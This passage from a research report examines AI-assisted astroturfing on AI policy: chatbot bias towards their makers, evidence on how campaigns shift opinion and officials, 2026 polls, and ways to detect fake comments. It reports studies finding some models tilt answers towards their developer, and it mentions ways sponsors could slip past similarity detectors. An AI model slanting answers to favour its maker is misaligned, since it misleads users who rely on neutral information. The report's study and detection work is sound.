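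Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because AI developers have an interest in it. OpenAI's Sam Altman chairs a nonprofit that studies basic income as a response to job losses from AI. Their experiment is therefore a fair model of a company secretly instructing its chatbot to promote a policy it favours, though it doesn't show that any company has done so.

A chatbot can also favour its maker without being told to argue for anything. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 different questions, such as whether the story was accurate or whether it was a reason to boycott the company. Other AI models scored how favourable each answer was to the company. To separate loyalty from general politeness, Finke and Casper checked whether a company's models answered more favourably about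 their maker than about other companies, after adjusting for how favourably the other models answered about the same stories.

| Company | Tilt towards itself, as a share of the largest possible |
|---|---|
| xAI | 15% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Anthropic | 5% |
| OpenAI | 4% |
| Alibaba, Meta, Google | None detected |

Most of these tilts are too small for a user to notice in one conversation. At all four companies whose models showed a tilt, the newest model tested had the smallest tilt or tied for the smallest. This may mean that the problem is shrinking or that newer models are better at detecting a test. Some Claude models, but no other company's models, included a warning that Anthropic had made them and that users should allow for this.

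Finke and Casper can't say why the tilts exist. A company might have trained its models to protect it, or the models might have picked up the tilt from flattering text in their training data. The name a model is given may also be enough to cause a tilt. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models that they were a different company's model, and the models' preference switched to that company. This suggests that at least some of the preference doesn't depend on a company's deliberate training.

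The tilt doesn't extend to every subject. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a test in which models estimated the chance that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035. Two OpenAI models gave the same estimate whether or not the question mentioned OpenAI, and a Google model was slightly more pessimistic when the question mentioned Google.

There appears to be no published test of whether chatbots favour their developers' positions on AI regulation. Finke and Casper came closest. Of their 25 questions, one asked whether a story was a reason to regulate the company more, and another asked what regulators should do about it. A DeepSeek model answered that an accusation against DeepSeek was no reason to regulate it further, but Finke and Casper picked that answer as an extreme example. They also combined the results for all 25 questions, so readers can't tell how the models did on regulation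 alone.

A model's bias towards its maker could also look different on policy than it does over a scandal. Anthropic funds a campaign for stricter rules, so a Claude model biased towards Anthropic might recommend more regulation, while another company's model with the same kind of bias might recommend less. A researcher could test for this by asking several companies' models about bills on which their makers have publicly taken opposite sides. If each model leaned towards its maker's position, and the lean changed when the researcher gave the model a different company's name, that would be good evidence of bias. If all the models gave much the same answer, bias towards their makers would be an unlikely explanation, though the answer could still be wrong.

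## Measured effects on opinion and on officials

A conversation with a chatbot can move opinion by about nine points out of 100, but most sponsors pay for advertisements, websites, comments and letters. These might change what people think, what people believe others think, or what officials do. A campaign can have one of these effects without the others. For example, the vendors in the net neutrality case submitted millions of comments to the docket without changing anyone's mind.

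### What people think

In an experiment published in 2011 by Cho and colleagues, students browsed sham climate websites. Some imitated the astroturf organisations that large polluters have reason to set up, and others imitated grassroots environmental groups. People who used the astroturf sites became more uncertain about the causes of global warming and humans' role in it than people who used the grassroots sites. Uncertainty may be enough to help a company facing a new rule, because legislators who aren't sure there is a problem can delay acting.

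Both kinds of site were trying to persuade, so the grassroots sites may have caused some of the gap by making their readers more certain. The students also read the pages because researchers asked them to, whereas most people never visit a front group's website, and those who do have often made up their minds.

Thomas Zerback and Florian Töpfl tested how comments under a news item affect readers' opinions. According to EU vs Disinfo, a European Union project that tracks Russian disinformation, the researchers invented Facebook teasers for stories about the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal, the 2016 American election and the use of toxic gas in Syria. Under each teaser they put two comments that doubted Russian or Syrian responsibility. The two comments shifted readers' opinions and made them less certain.

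Zerback and Töpfl also tested three ways of protecting readers beforehand. A general warning about manipulation did very little, and so did a warning that rebutted different arguments from those in the comments. Rebutting the exact argument worked, but the protection disappeared within two weeks. Protecting the public from a campaign about a draft AI rule would therefore require knowing the campaign's arguments in advance and rebutting them shortly before people saw them, which would be difficult when few people know the rule exists.

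Experiments on election advertising are much larger, and their results are less alarming. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck pooled 59 randomised experiments from the 2016 presidential campaign, with about 34,000 participants. Some people watched a campaign advertisement and others an unrelated one. On average, a campaign advertisement moved ratings of the candidate it was about by roughly a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* later corrected eight numbers in the paper, none of which changes a conclusion.

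Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found that the effects were small regardless of who paid for the advertisement, who watched it, what it said or when it ran. They looked for large effects on particular people that the small average could have hidden, for instance if an advertisement won over independents and annoyed partisans, but didn't find them.

Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised digital advertisements across voting precincts and compared the Democratic share of the actual vote, which surveys taken just after an advertisement can't measure. The advertisements appeared more than 1.1 million times, and their effect on the vote was small. The estimate was fairly precise, so the study is unlikely to have missed a large effect.

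These results apply better to election advertising by AI super PACs than to advertising about AI policy. By the autumn of 2016, almost every American had an opinion of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, so one more advertisement could make little difference. Far fewer people have an opinion about whether Congress should override state AI laws. An advertisement might influence them more because it could be the first thing they hear on the subject, although an opinion based on one short advertisement may not last.

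Field experiments could measure how much companies' issue campaigns change opinion, but none appear to have been published. A company could run its advertisements in a randomly chosen half of a state's towns and poll residents in all of them, and some companies may have done so privately. Academics haven't filled the gap, and Boman (2023) points out that the debate about fake news has concentrated on social media platforms, news organisations and media literacy, and has largely ignored the public relations firms that use the same tactics. The evidence from real corporate campaigns therefore consists mostly of outcomes such as Proposition 22's 59% of the vote, and nobody knows what the vote would have been without the $200 million campaign.

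### What people believe others think

In many experiments, people's attitudes have shifted towards what they believe their peers think. This is often sensible, because agreement among many people who have looked into a question independently is evidence. Astroturfing exploits this habit by making one sponsor look like many independent people, and it could work even on someone who finds none of the arguments convincing.

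Zerback and Töpfl found that forged comments bias readers' impressions of public opinion. This is plausible because a reader who sees only two sceptical comments has little other evidence of what the public thinks. But an impression formed from two comments under one story should be easy to change. Nobody seems to have measured whether months of paid posts about AI leave people with a lasting false belief about what the country thinks.

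Officials can also hold such false beliefs, and theirs matter more. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found a link between congressional staff's contacts with business and their misjudgements of their districts. This is only a correlation, but it bears more directly on the concern about AI policy than anything measured on Facebook readers.

### When people learn who paid

Naming the sponsor should weaken a hidden campaign, but researchers have not measured well how much it weakens one run by a company. The warnings that Zerback and Töpfl tested failed, which suggests that vague disclosure, such as the bare "ad" label on Build American AI's lifestyle posts, won't have much effect.

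Two groups left OpenAI's child safety coalition when news of the company's funding broke. Ordinary readers may never hear such news, or may have forgotten by then where a particular claim came from, so they can't discount it because of its source. An exposed campaign may therefore lose allies but keep most of its effect on the public.

A researcher could check this by showing people a front group's message, naming the sponsor to half of them a week later, and then asking everyone about the policy. If the half who learned the sponsor's name held views similar to those of people who never saw the message, late disclosure would be an effective remedy.

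### Mass comments at the Environmental Protection Agency

Researchers have studied officials mostly through rulemaking, since agencies publish the draft, the comments and the final rule. In *Lost in the Flood*, Balla, Beck and colleagues examined 1,049 mass comment campaigns during 22 rulemakings at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) between 2012 and 2017. The agency responded to the vast majority of the campaigns, though it cited them less often than it cited other comments. There was little consistency between what the campaigns asked for and the content of the final rules.

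That finding is reassuring about one technique at one agency. It is weaker evidence about industry, because most of the sponsors were industry's opponents. In *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns*, Prasad sorts a related set of 691 EPA campaigns by sponsor. Environmental groups ran 411 of them, while agriculture, energy and other industries together ran 198, or 29%.

The EPA could also recognise the campaigns because their comments were identical or nearly so. An agency that recognises 10,000 copies of a letter can answer it once. Balla and colleagues' result doesn't cover the case where the same sponsor uses a language model to send 10,000 differently worded letters, which staff might take for 10,000 separate opinions.

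Form-letter campaigns have already reached AI policy. Tran and colleagues found at least 2,024 form comments among the submissions to federal AI proceedings. They print two that share most of their text, one from "an everyday American" who works as an animation artist and the other from "an everyday American" who owns a small business. Both object to OpenAI's and Google's requests for exceptions to copyright law. The senders may be sincere, and the campaign opposed the AI companies. Tran and colleagues excluded such comments from their analysis, partly because earlier research had found that mass comments have little measurable influence on final rules.

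Very large numbers of comments have also become less unusual. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) finds that the average number of comments agencies published on regulations.gov rose from about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025, mainly because a few dockets drew enormous responses. Marcum and Paine, who both used to read public comments for the government, write that a high count can act as a "social barometer" but can also bury the few comments that would help officials improve a rule. A hidden campaign might therefore do damage even if officials ignore its comments, by making the useful ones harder to find.

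### Pressure that goes through Congress

*Policy Influence* tests whether campaigns work indirectly, through the politicians who oversee an agency. Winning these politicians' attention is often the main purpose of a large pressure campaign. The paper sorts commenters into coalitions and checks, for a random sample of rules, whether each coalition got what it wanted. Members of Congress tended to be more involved when there was a large pressure campaign, and coalitions with more members of Congress on their side were more likely to win. However, a controversial rule would attract both letters and legislators, so the letters may not have caused the legislators' involvement.

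*Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) examines comments from members of Congress on rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, proposed between 2010 and 2022. The commission was no more likely to cite committee chairs and members of the majority party than their less powerful colleagues, but it responded more to higher-quality comments. A legislator who forwards a campaign's talking points may therefore get little visible response from this agency. Citations in a final rule wouldn't reveal private pressure, such as a committee chair's phone call or a threat to cut the budget.

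### Do businesses get what they ask for?

Jason and Susan Yackee found in 2006 that comments from businesses influenced the content of final rules but comments from other groups did not. Earlier researchers had found little sign of a business advantage. Later work by Susan Yackee and others, which Tran and colleagues review, supports the idea that well-resourced commenters have disproportionate influence.

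An agency that changes a rule in the direction businesses requested may have done so because the request was sound. Companies know what a piece of equipment costs and how long it takes to install. In a survey of 115 former EPA regulators cited by Tran and colleagues, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But technical material isn't always good. Another study in the same review found that opponents of federal tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on research that lacked peer review or came from people with a conflict of interest.

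Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that most citations to comments led to no change in the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge these groups to protect themselves in court while keeping their freedom to decide. A lobbyist who shows a client citations in a final rule as evidence of influence may therefore be pointing to comments the agency rejected.

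Love's result and the Yackees' can both be right. Suppose a trade association makes 200 requests across a year's rules and wins 20% of them, while a patients' group makes ten and wins 30%. The patients' group has the higher success rate, but the association gets 40 changes to the group's three. All of these studies start from the published draft, but Holm and Goodwin cite research showing that organised interests have extensive influence both before and during the comment period. A company that has already shaped the draft may need no changes.

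Whether agencies make a change also depends on what commenters ask for. *When Will They Listen?* examines rules with a large economic impact and finds that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Agencies granted requests to clarify the wording more than half the time, and requests to change the policy significantly less often. They gave their most detailed replies to arguments about the rule's legal basis, but rarely changed the policy in response.

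*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) examines individual obligations in EPA rules, meaning each separate deadline, threshold, exemption or reporting duty. Fan and Yao used a language model to help match 70,075 comments from 36 rulemakings to the obligations the comments discussed, then checked what happened to each obligation in the final rule.

| Obligations | Share that the agency revised |
|---|---|
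| Five or more commenters discussed it | 69.0% |
| Fewer than five did | 51.5% |
| At least one commenter opposed it | 62.3% |
| At least one commenter supported it | 68.3% |

Much of the gap between the top two rows may come from differences between rules rather than from influence. Controversial rules attract comments and also change a lot for other reasons. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the gap shrank and became uncertain. They estimate that an obligation with a 50% chance of revision would have about a 61% chance once five people had discussed it, but the data fit anything from 45% to 74%. Most of the revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned.

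The bottom two rows are less consistent with the idea that agencies go by the number of comments on each side. If they did, opposition should lead to more revision than support, and it didn't. However, some obligations drew comments from both sides and so appear in both rows, which would make the two rates look more alike.

Fan and Yao also compared the numbers of organisations and individuals commenting on the obligations that drew the most comments. Organisations were the majority of commenters on 87% of the obligations where the agency only tidied the wording and 57% of those where it changed the substance. This pattern doesn't suggest that businesses controlled the EPA's decisions. But Fan and Yao had to guess from a comment's title whether an organisation had sent it, and a stricter method halved the number of organisations. They also grouped trade associations with environmental charities,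 so their figures can't confirm or refute what the Yackees found about businesses.

### How small averages can hide large effects

Sponsors want to influence officials, and a campaign's average effect on voters does not measure that influence. If a campaign changes the minds of one in 200 adults in a congressional district with 600,000 adults, opinion shifts by half a percentage point, which no ordinary poll could detect. But that is 3,000 people, and if one in 15 of them writes, the representative receives 200 letters. The survey experiment that Henderson and colleagues ran suggests that this many letters would make staff much more likely to mention the issue to the representative. A campaign that recruits people who already agree can produce the same 200 letters without changing anyone's opinion.

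Policy decisions are also often made by a few people. Southern California's gas appliance rule failed 7-5, and only a small group of staff may draft a federal rule. A grant to a well-chosen charity can bring them an argument from a source they trust, as in the cases that Bertrand and colleagues collected. Such a grant doesn't affect public opinion because it is aimed at officials.

Averages across campaigns mislead in a similar way. If 20 companies each spend $1 million trying to change a rule, 19 might get nothing and one might get an exemption worth $100 million. A researcher who studied all 20 would correctly report that campaigns and outcomes are only weakly related, even though the companies together received $5 for every dollar they spent. Journalists would write about the one that succeeded, and their readers would wrongly conclude that such campaigns usually work.

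The advertising experiments can't exclude large effects on officials, and the studies of agencies exclude only a consistent effect across many rules. But none of this shows that large effects on officials are common.

### Public opinion on AI during the spending

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. Over the same period, Americans became more hostile to data centres and no more favourable towards AI. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% (often given as 70%) opposed building a data centre locally in March 2026, including 48% who were strongly opposed. By comparison, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Gallup had never asked about data centres before, so its poll can't show a trend.

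Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) can, because the centre asked the same questions twice:

| | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% |
| Support them | 21% | 14% |
| Say government has done "too little" to regulate AI | Statistically the same | 68% |
| Expect AI's effect on the country to be negative | 42% | 39% |

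Polls by Gallup and Annenberg in March differed by 22 points on how many people opposed a local data centre, probably because Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed one. Among Annenberg's respondents who took a side, 70% were opposed, almost exactly Gallup's figure. By the summer, that share had risen to 81%. An official who saw only one of the March polls could conclude either that most people opposed data centres or that most did not, depending on the poll. A sponsor could get a convenient poll result through the choice of answer options alone, without asking a misleading question.

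The demand for regulation is bipartisan. In the summer survey, 58% of Republicans, 61% of independents and 80% of Democrats said the government had done too little, and only 8% of all respondents said it had done too much. There appears to be no comparable series on preemption, and these answers don't show what respondents think about it. Someone who thinks the government has done too little might want a strict federal law that replaces the states' laws, or might want the states to keep regulating because Congress has done nothing, so both of the large AI super PAC networks could cite the 68% figure.

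Some of the industry's favourite themes, such as jobs and the race with China, which featured in Build American AI's influencer posts, had not caught on with the public by the summer. In an Annenberg survey, people who expected AI to harm employment outnumbered those who expected it to help by 46 percentage points. On competition with China, those who expected harm led by 38 points.

The posts about AI and family routines may have had a better chance. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. The gap remained after Annenberg controlled for party, age, education and other differences. People who dislike AI presumably also avoid it, so the gap doesn't prove that using it changes minds. Even if it does, more use wouldn't win much local support for data centres, because 60% of heavy users opposed having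 one nearby, close to the 64% among people who never used AI.

### Why a hostile trend doesn't settle the matter

The polls can't show whether the campaigns reduced opposition to data centres, increased it or had no effect. Opposition rose by 12 points. Without the campaigns it might have risen by 15, which would mean they held it down by three, or by nine, which would mean they added three. Annenberg would have recorded 61% in either case. Electricity bills, local protests and news coverage were changing at the same time, and their combined effect could easily have been much larger than that of the campaigns.

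The steady demand for regulation is also hard to interpret. Public First was spending to support stricter rules while Leading the Future was spending to support lighter ones, so both campaigns could have changed opinions and their effects cancelled out in the average. Most of the super PACs' advertisements didn't mention AI, so they were unlikely to change opinions of AI regulation, and the lack of change isn't evidence of whether they helped the candidates.

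Some of the spending may also have been a response to hostility. If sponsors spent more in places where people were already turning against data centres, a simple comparison would show the most opposition where spending was highest, even if the advertisements worked. Sponsors could avoid this problem by choosing at random which towns to leave out of a campaign. Without their help, a researcher could poll the same residents of two neighbouring areas before and after a campaign that reached only one of the areas.

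Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political money, contrasts the $180 million with Gallup's 70% and argues that the industry's money is drowning out the public's concerns. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the total includes Anthropic's money, much of which went to a group that campaigns for stronger AI rules, and because opponents of data centres told Gallup mainly about water, energy, pollution and local quality of life. But the Center worries mainly about what candidates and officials pay attention to, which a poll of the public can't measure. Even if a legislature had weakened an AI bill, a poll could still find, as it does now, that 68% of the public say government is doing too little.

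The table sets out the best evidence for each outcome. The confidence ratings apply to campaigns without chatbots.

| Outcome | Best evidence | Size | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions of well-known candidates | Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's 59 experiments; the precinct test by Coppock and colleagues | About 0.05 of a point on a five-point scale; little change in votes | High |
| Certainty about disputed facts | Cho and colleagues' sham websites; Zerback and Töpfl's forged comments | People became less certain after brief exposure | Moderate that it happens; low on how long it lasts |
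| Opinions on obscure policies, such as preemption | No field experiment | Unknown, possibly larger than for candidates | Very low |
| Beliefs about what others think | Zerback and Töpfl's forged comments | Some bias in the sponsor's favour | Low |
| Public demand for AI regulation, 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center's repeated survey | No detectable change over four months | High for the trend; none for the campaigns' effect |
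| Agencies' response to recognisable mass comments | Balla and colleagues on 1,049 EPA campaigns | Usually a reply, little link to the final rule | Moderate |
| Agencies' response to business comments | Yackee and Yackee; Love's 854 rules | Some advantage, but about two-thirds of all citations to comments bring no change | Moderate that an advantage exists; low on its size |
| Congressional offices' attention to letters | Henderson and colleagues' survey of 101 senior staff | From 2.1 to 3.4 on a four-point scale when letters rose from two to 200 | Moderate for attention; low for votes |
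| A single close decision | Case studies, such as the Southern California vote | Anything from nothing to the whole outcome | Very low |

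## How hidden campaigns are detected

A sponsor who wants officials to count each letter separately has to hide what the letters have in common. To find the connection, investigators can analyse the wording, check when and from where the messages arrived, ask the supposed senders whether they sent them, or trace links and payments back to a sponsor. The 2017 net neutrality docket was a difficult test of most of these methods. The FCC published the comments, researchers analysed them within months, and New York's attorney general later found out who had produced most of the fake comments.

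### Comparing the wording

The usual measure of overlap between two texts is Jaccard similarity. A program lists every sequence of, say, three consecutive words in each letter. It then divides the number of different sequences that both letters contain by the number that appear in at least one. If two letters have 100 different sequences each and share 80, the pair contains 120 different sequences (80 shared, plus 20 found only in each letter), so the similarity is 80/120, or about 0.67. Scores range from 0, for letters with no sequence in common, to 1, for identical letters.

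An analyst has to choose the score at which two letters count as a match. With a cut-off of 0.7, the two letters in the example narrowly avoid being matched. A few edits are enough to get below that cut-off. Changing one word in the middle of a letter alters all three sequences that contain it. Six well-spaced changes in a 102-word letter therefore alter 18 of its 100 sequences, and its similarity to the original falls to 82/118, or 0.69.

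Checking every pair in a docket of 22 million comments would take about 240 trillion comparisons, but a method called MinHash avoids most of them. A program uses a scrambling formula to convert each sequence in a comment into a number, then keeps only the smallest. The chance that two comments have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with 100 formulas gives each comment a fingerprint of 100 numbers, and two comments with a similarity of 0.67 will match on about 67 of them. The program then needs to examine only pairs whose fingerprints partly match. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of 42.3 million comments on federal rules, applied MinHash to its comments from regulations.gov. It found 1,517 clusters of more than 100 comments, which probably came from organised campaigns.

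A high similarity score between two comments is good evidence of a common source, because people who write independently seldom produce the same sentences. *Exploratory analysis of text duplication in peer-review reveals peer-review fraud* (2022) compared referees' reports on scientific papers and found that pairs very rarely had a sentence-level similarity above 0.5. In a public consultation, though, the common source is often a form letter that an advocacy group has openly offered its members.

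The net neutrality docket was full of form letters. Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor (2017) found in the Pew Research Center report *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* that only 6% of 21.7 million comments were unique. They used a strict cut-off for similarity, so a two-sentence comment did not match another that contained only its first sentence. Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2020) reports that a simpler search, for 25 distinctive phrases, was enough to identify 90% of the comments in a sample as form letters.

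Searching for exact phrases works less well when a sponsor has varied the wording. HackerNoon's *More than a million pro-repeal net neutrality comments were likely faked* (2017) describes how the data scientist Jeff Kao addressed this problem. He removed exact copies, which left 2,955,182 different texts. He then represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words of similar meaning, and averaged the lists for all the words in each text. A clustering program grouped texts whose averages were close.

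The program found nearly 150 groups. The largest group in favour of repeal contained the 1.3 million comments that one campaign had generated by swapping phrases in a template. Hardly any two were identical, and a reader would have struggled to notice the resemblance among 22 million comments. Once the program had grouped them, Kao could easily work out the template and check which comments fitted it.

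Comments written by a language model have no shared template for investigators to reconstruct. For example, "This rule will make it harder for my family to pay the bills" and "We already struggle with household costs, and the new regulation would add to them" make the same complaint but have no three-word sequence in common, so their Jaccard similarity, measured on those sequences, is zero.

Newer programs called embedding models can match comments even when their wording differs. They convert whole passages into numbers that reflect context as well as individual words. *Implementing Federal-Wide Comment Analysis Tools* (CDO Council, 2021) describes a pilot for American agencies in which such models caught synonyms and paraphrases that literal matching would have missed. The pilot team estimated from a small trial that grouping comments this way would save staff 45 hours per 1,000 comments.

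Embedding models can flag letters with similar meanings, but two strangers who both worry about their heating bills will also write similar letters. The similarity score doesn't show whether a sponsor or a shared problem is the reason. Lowering the cut-off to catch more paraphrases also catches more people who just agree with one another. A sponsor can also avoid this method by giving a language model 50 different arguments to distribute among the letters.

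Investigators have stronger evidence when they obtain the sponsor's own template. After Australia consulted the public on vaping rules, Michelle Jongenelis of the University of Melbourne read all 1,405 submissions from people who identified themselves as e-cigarette users. *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (Davey, 2023) reports that 370 of the submissions, or 26%, contained text from an industry campaign that had not disclosed its tobacco funding. This figure probably understates the campaign's reach, because it leaves out anyone who put the template's arguments in their own words. It also doesn't show how many of the 370 submitters already held those opinions.

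### Timing, addresses and accounts that post together

Messages also carry information that their writers did not choose, such as the time they arrived. Pew's researchers found nine occasions on which the FCC received more than 75,000 comments in a single second. At 7:18:04 p.m. on 24 May 2017, for example, 86,237 comments arrived. No two were exactly alike, but they used similar phrases in the same order, much like those in the group Kao found. Their timing showed that somebody had sent them all at once, even though the wording varied.

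The largest burst of comments had an innocent explanation. On 19 July, 475,482 comments arrived in one second, nearly all in favour of net neutrality. Fight for the Future's *The FCC sabotaged its own public comments process* (2017) explains that campaigners had collected comments on a website and uploaded them in one spreadsheet, as the FCC had encouraged groups to do. The FCC's timestamp recorded the upload, and supporters could have signed at any time before it. The group complained that Pew had cast suspicion on real people without asking about the upload. Rainie (2017) replied for Pew that the report had called bulk filing neither wrong nor sinister. That is true, but a reader who saw the figure alongside talk of bots could easily have missed the caveat.

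Timing is also easy to disguise. A program can send 20,000 emails over three weeks, mostly in the evening, as real people would.

Pew found that 57% of the comments sent to the FCC came with an email address that was either temporary or attached to at least one other comment. More than 8 million used temporary addresses. Many of these were probably among the 7.7 million comments that the attorney general later traced to one student, since the totals are close. The FCC's form was supposed to check that each address worked, but only 3% of comments had definitely passed the check.

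A shared email or internet address is a reason to look further but not proof of a hidden campaign, because couples sometimes share an email account and an office or library may connect all its users through one internet address. Outsiders can rarely examine this evidence, because agencies hold the technical data and often keep it private.

Investigators can also check whether the senders' personal details appear in stolen data. Inverse's *Fake net neutrality remarks* describes a BuzzFeed News investigation that connected comments from the firm Media Bridge to identities exposed in a data breach. Some matches are expected, because real commenters can be victims of a breach too. If a breach exposed 20% of adults, about 20% of genuine commenters should appear in it by chance. Somebody almost certainly took the names from the stolen file if 90% of a campaign's supposed senders appear in it.

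On social media, investigators can also see which accounts repeatedly act together. Franziska Keller and colleagues developed a method for finding such accounts using a South Korean case. The country's secret service had tried to influence the 2012 elections, and investigators had found account names on its agents' laptops. The method links two accounts if they post the same message within a minute of each other, or if they repost the same message within a minute of each other on at least ten occasions.

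Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, applied the method to 33 large campaigns, most of which Twitter had exposed. On average it caught 74% of a campaign's accounts. For the Russian campaign aimed at Americans before the 2016 election, it caught more than 80% and wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary American users.

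Schoch and colleagues attribute this success to the sponsor's difficulty in supervising its workers. People paid to pose as citizens have little reason to write a new message for each account, and they tend to post during office hours. Real supporters pick up messages from one another over a longer period and vary them. Participants in a German campaign to encourage Covid vaccination, which the team judged to be genuinely grassroots, looked much like ordinary users on this measure, even though they openly coordinated to some extent.

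The 74% may be too optimistic for campaigns that nobody has exposed. Twitter may have found many of the accounts by looking for similar patterns, so the test may have included mainly campaigns that were easy to catch this way. The South Korean case partly addresses this concern because those account names came from laptops. But *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* found that accounts in the Chinese and Iranian campaigns from 2019 showed little or no coordination over short intervals compared with the baseline. Governments also ran most of these campaigns. An industry-funded campaign that pays real influencers to write their own posts might never produce two identical messages, so an investigator would have to compare the links the influencers share.

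### Asking the supposed senders

None of these methods can establish whether a particular person agreed to a message. The obvious way to find out is to ask that person. When Southern California's air regulator did so, three of the five people who replied disowned the emails sent in their names. An opinion piece in the Star-Telegram accurately describes this as "a majority of respondents" but does not mention that the majority was three people.

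A Wilson interval shows how little five replies can establish. It gives a range for the true proportion p when a sample of n people produces a proportion p̂, using z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p̂ = 0.6 and n = 5, the result is 0.56 ± 0.33, or about 23% to 88%. A more cautious, exact calculation gives the 15% to 95% mentioned earlier. The agency correctly told reporters that it had too few replies to draw a definitive conclusion.

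The agency would have needed about 377 replies to estimate the false share of 20,000 emails to within five percentage points, or about 100 to estimate it to within ten. Five of the 172 people it wrote to replied. At that rate, it would have had to write to about 13,000 people to get 377 replies.

Even that would not have settled the matter, because the interval is valid only if people who reply resemble those who don't. If 60% of the 377 disowned their emails, the false share of the 13,000 could be anywhere from under 2%, if everyone who didn't reply had really written, to nearly 99%, if none of them had. The agency would have done better to choose 400 senders at random and follow up with them by phone and post. If 360 eventually answered and 240 of them disowned their emails, between 60% and 70% of the 400 emails would be false, whatever the other 40 people would have answered. Even allowing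 five points for sampling error, most of the 13,000 emails would be false.

Comparing commenters on both sides of a debate can also help detect fake comments. Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People Who Said* (2017) describes two surveys of people named on net neutrality comments. The *Wall Street Journal* contacted 2,757 of them, and 72% said they had not posted the comments. Startup Policy Lab wrote to a random sample of 450,000 commenters on both sides. Among those who replied, 88% of those named on comments for repeal disowned them, compared with 4% for comments in favour of keeping the rules.

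Resentful people may be more likely to answer such a survey, and some people forget what they have signed. But these problems should affect both sides to some extent, so they can hardly explain a gap of 84 points. The 4% also suggests that forgetting is not very common, at least within a few months.

The survey missed the student's fakes, however, because the names on them were invented and there was no one to reply. Asking senders can reveal how often a campaign misused real people's names, but to find invented people, an agency has to check whether the names and addresses exist.

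Volunteers in Southern California have tried a different approach. Their website, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, lets residents search for their names among the emails opposing the gas appliance rules. It could help a prosecutor find more witnesses, but it can't show what share of the emails were false, because people who find an email they didn't send have much more reason to get in touch than people who find one they did.

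### AI-text detectors

Some programs try to identify machine-written text directly. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) describes several types. One measures how predictable a text is to a language model, since machine-written text tends to be more predictable. Another, which includes the commercial detector Pangram, learns from paired examples of human and machine writing. Developers can also make a model leave a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in its choice of words, but a sponsor can avoid this by using a model that doesn't leave one.

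How far an official can trust a detector's result depends on how many of the comments are AI-written to begin with. Suppose 5% of 10,000 comments are, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of human comments. It flags 450 of the 500 AI-written comments and 95 of the 9,500 human ones. Of the 545 comments it flags, 95 are therefore human, or about one in six. The table shows how this changes with the share of AI-written comments:

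| AI-written share of 10,000 comments | AI-written comments flagged | Human comments flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 1% |
| 5% | 450 | 95 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 45 | About 100 | 69% |

The same problem affects the search for accounts that post together. Even a 1% false alarm rate would produce 10,000 false accusations among a million ordinary users.

Flags are more useful for estimating a total than for judging individual comments. If the agency knows the detector's error rates, it can subtract the expected false alarms from the 5.45% of comments flagged and correct for the ones missed: (0.0545 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.05. It can then report that about 5% of the docket is AI-written, even though it can't say for certain which comments those are. The estimate will be too low if the sponsor has edited the text to evade detection. Another method estimates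 the AI-written share of a whole collection without flagging any single text. Researchers used it on reviews for AI conferences and estimated that AI had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text.

The choice of cut-off can also determine how much AI use a study finds. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) labels comments as AI-assisted if their "human probability" scores fall in the lowest 30% of the sample. That may be good enough for comparing writing styles, but it would label 30% of the comments as AI-assisted even if nobody had used AI.

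Johnston's use of Pangram on The Wire by Acutus was better supported. Pangram classified about 65 of the site's 94 articles as fully AI-written. If people had written all of them, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about one on average. The site's code provided separate evidence that AI had produced the articles.

AI comments may also differ from human ones in what they argue. *DOCKET* asked models how they would change proposed rules and compared their answers with real comments. The style was convincing, but only 5% of one model's claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30% of people's. About 60% of the model's claims were about procedure, compared with 16% of people's, and it hardly ever argued from personal experience. A docket in which hundreds of supposed householders calmly discuss procedure would therefore deserve a closer look. A sponsor can tell a model to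 be angry and oppose the rule, but in the study, giving models a persona changed their stance much more than the range of arguments they used.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not establish whether real people chose to submit the comments, which is usually what an official needs to know. It would have passed all 18 million fake net neutrality comments from 2017, because campaigns could not yet use capable language models. It would also have flagged most of the replies from Philip Morris's online tool, although real people chose to submit them.

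### Following links, code and money

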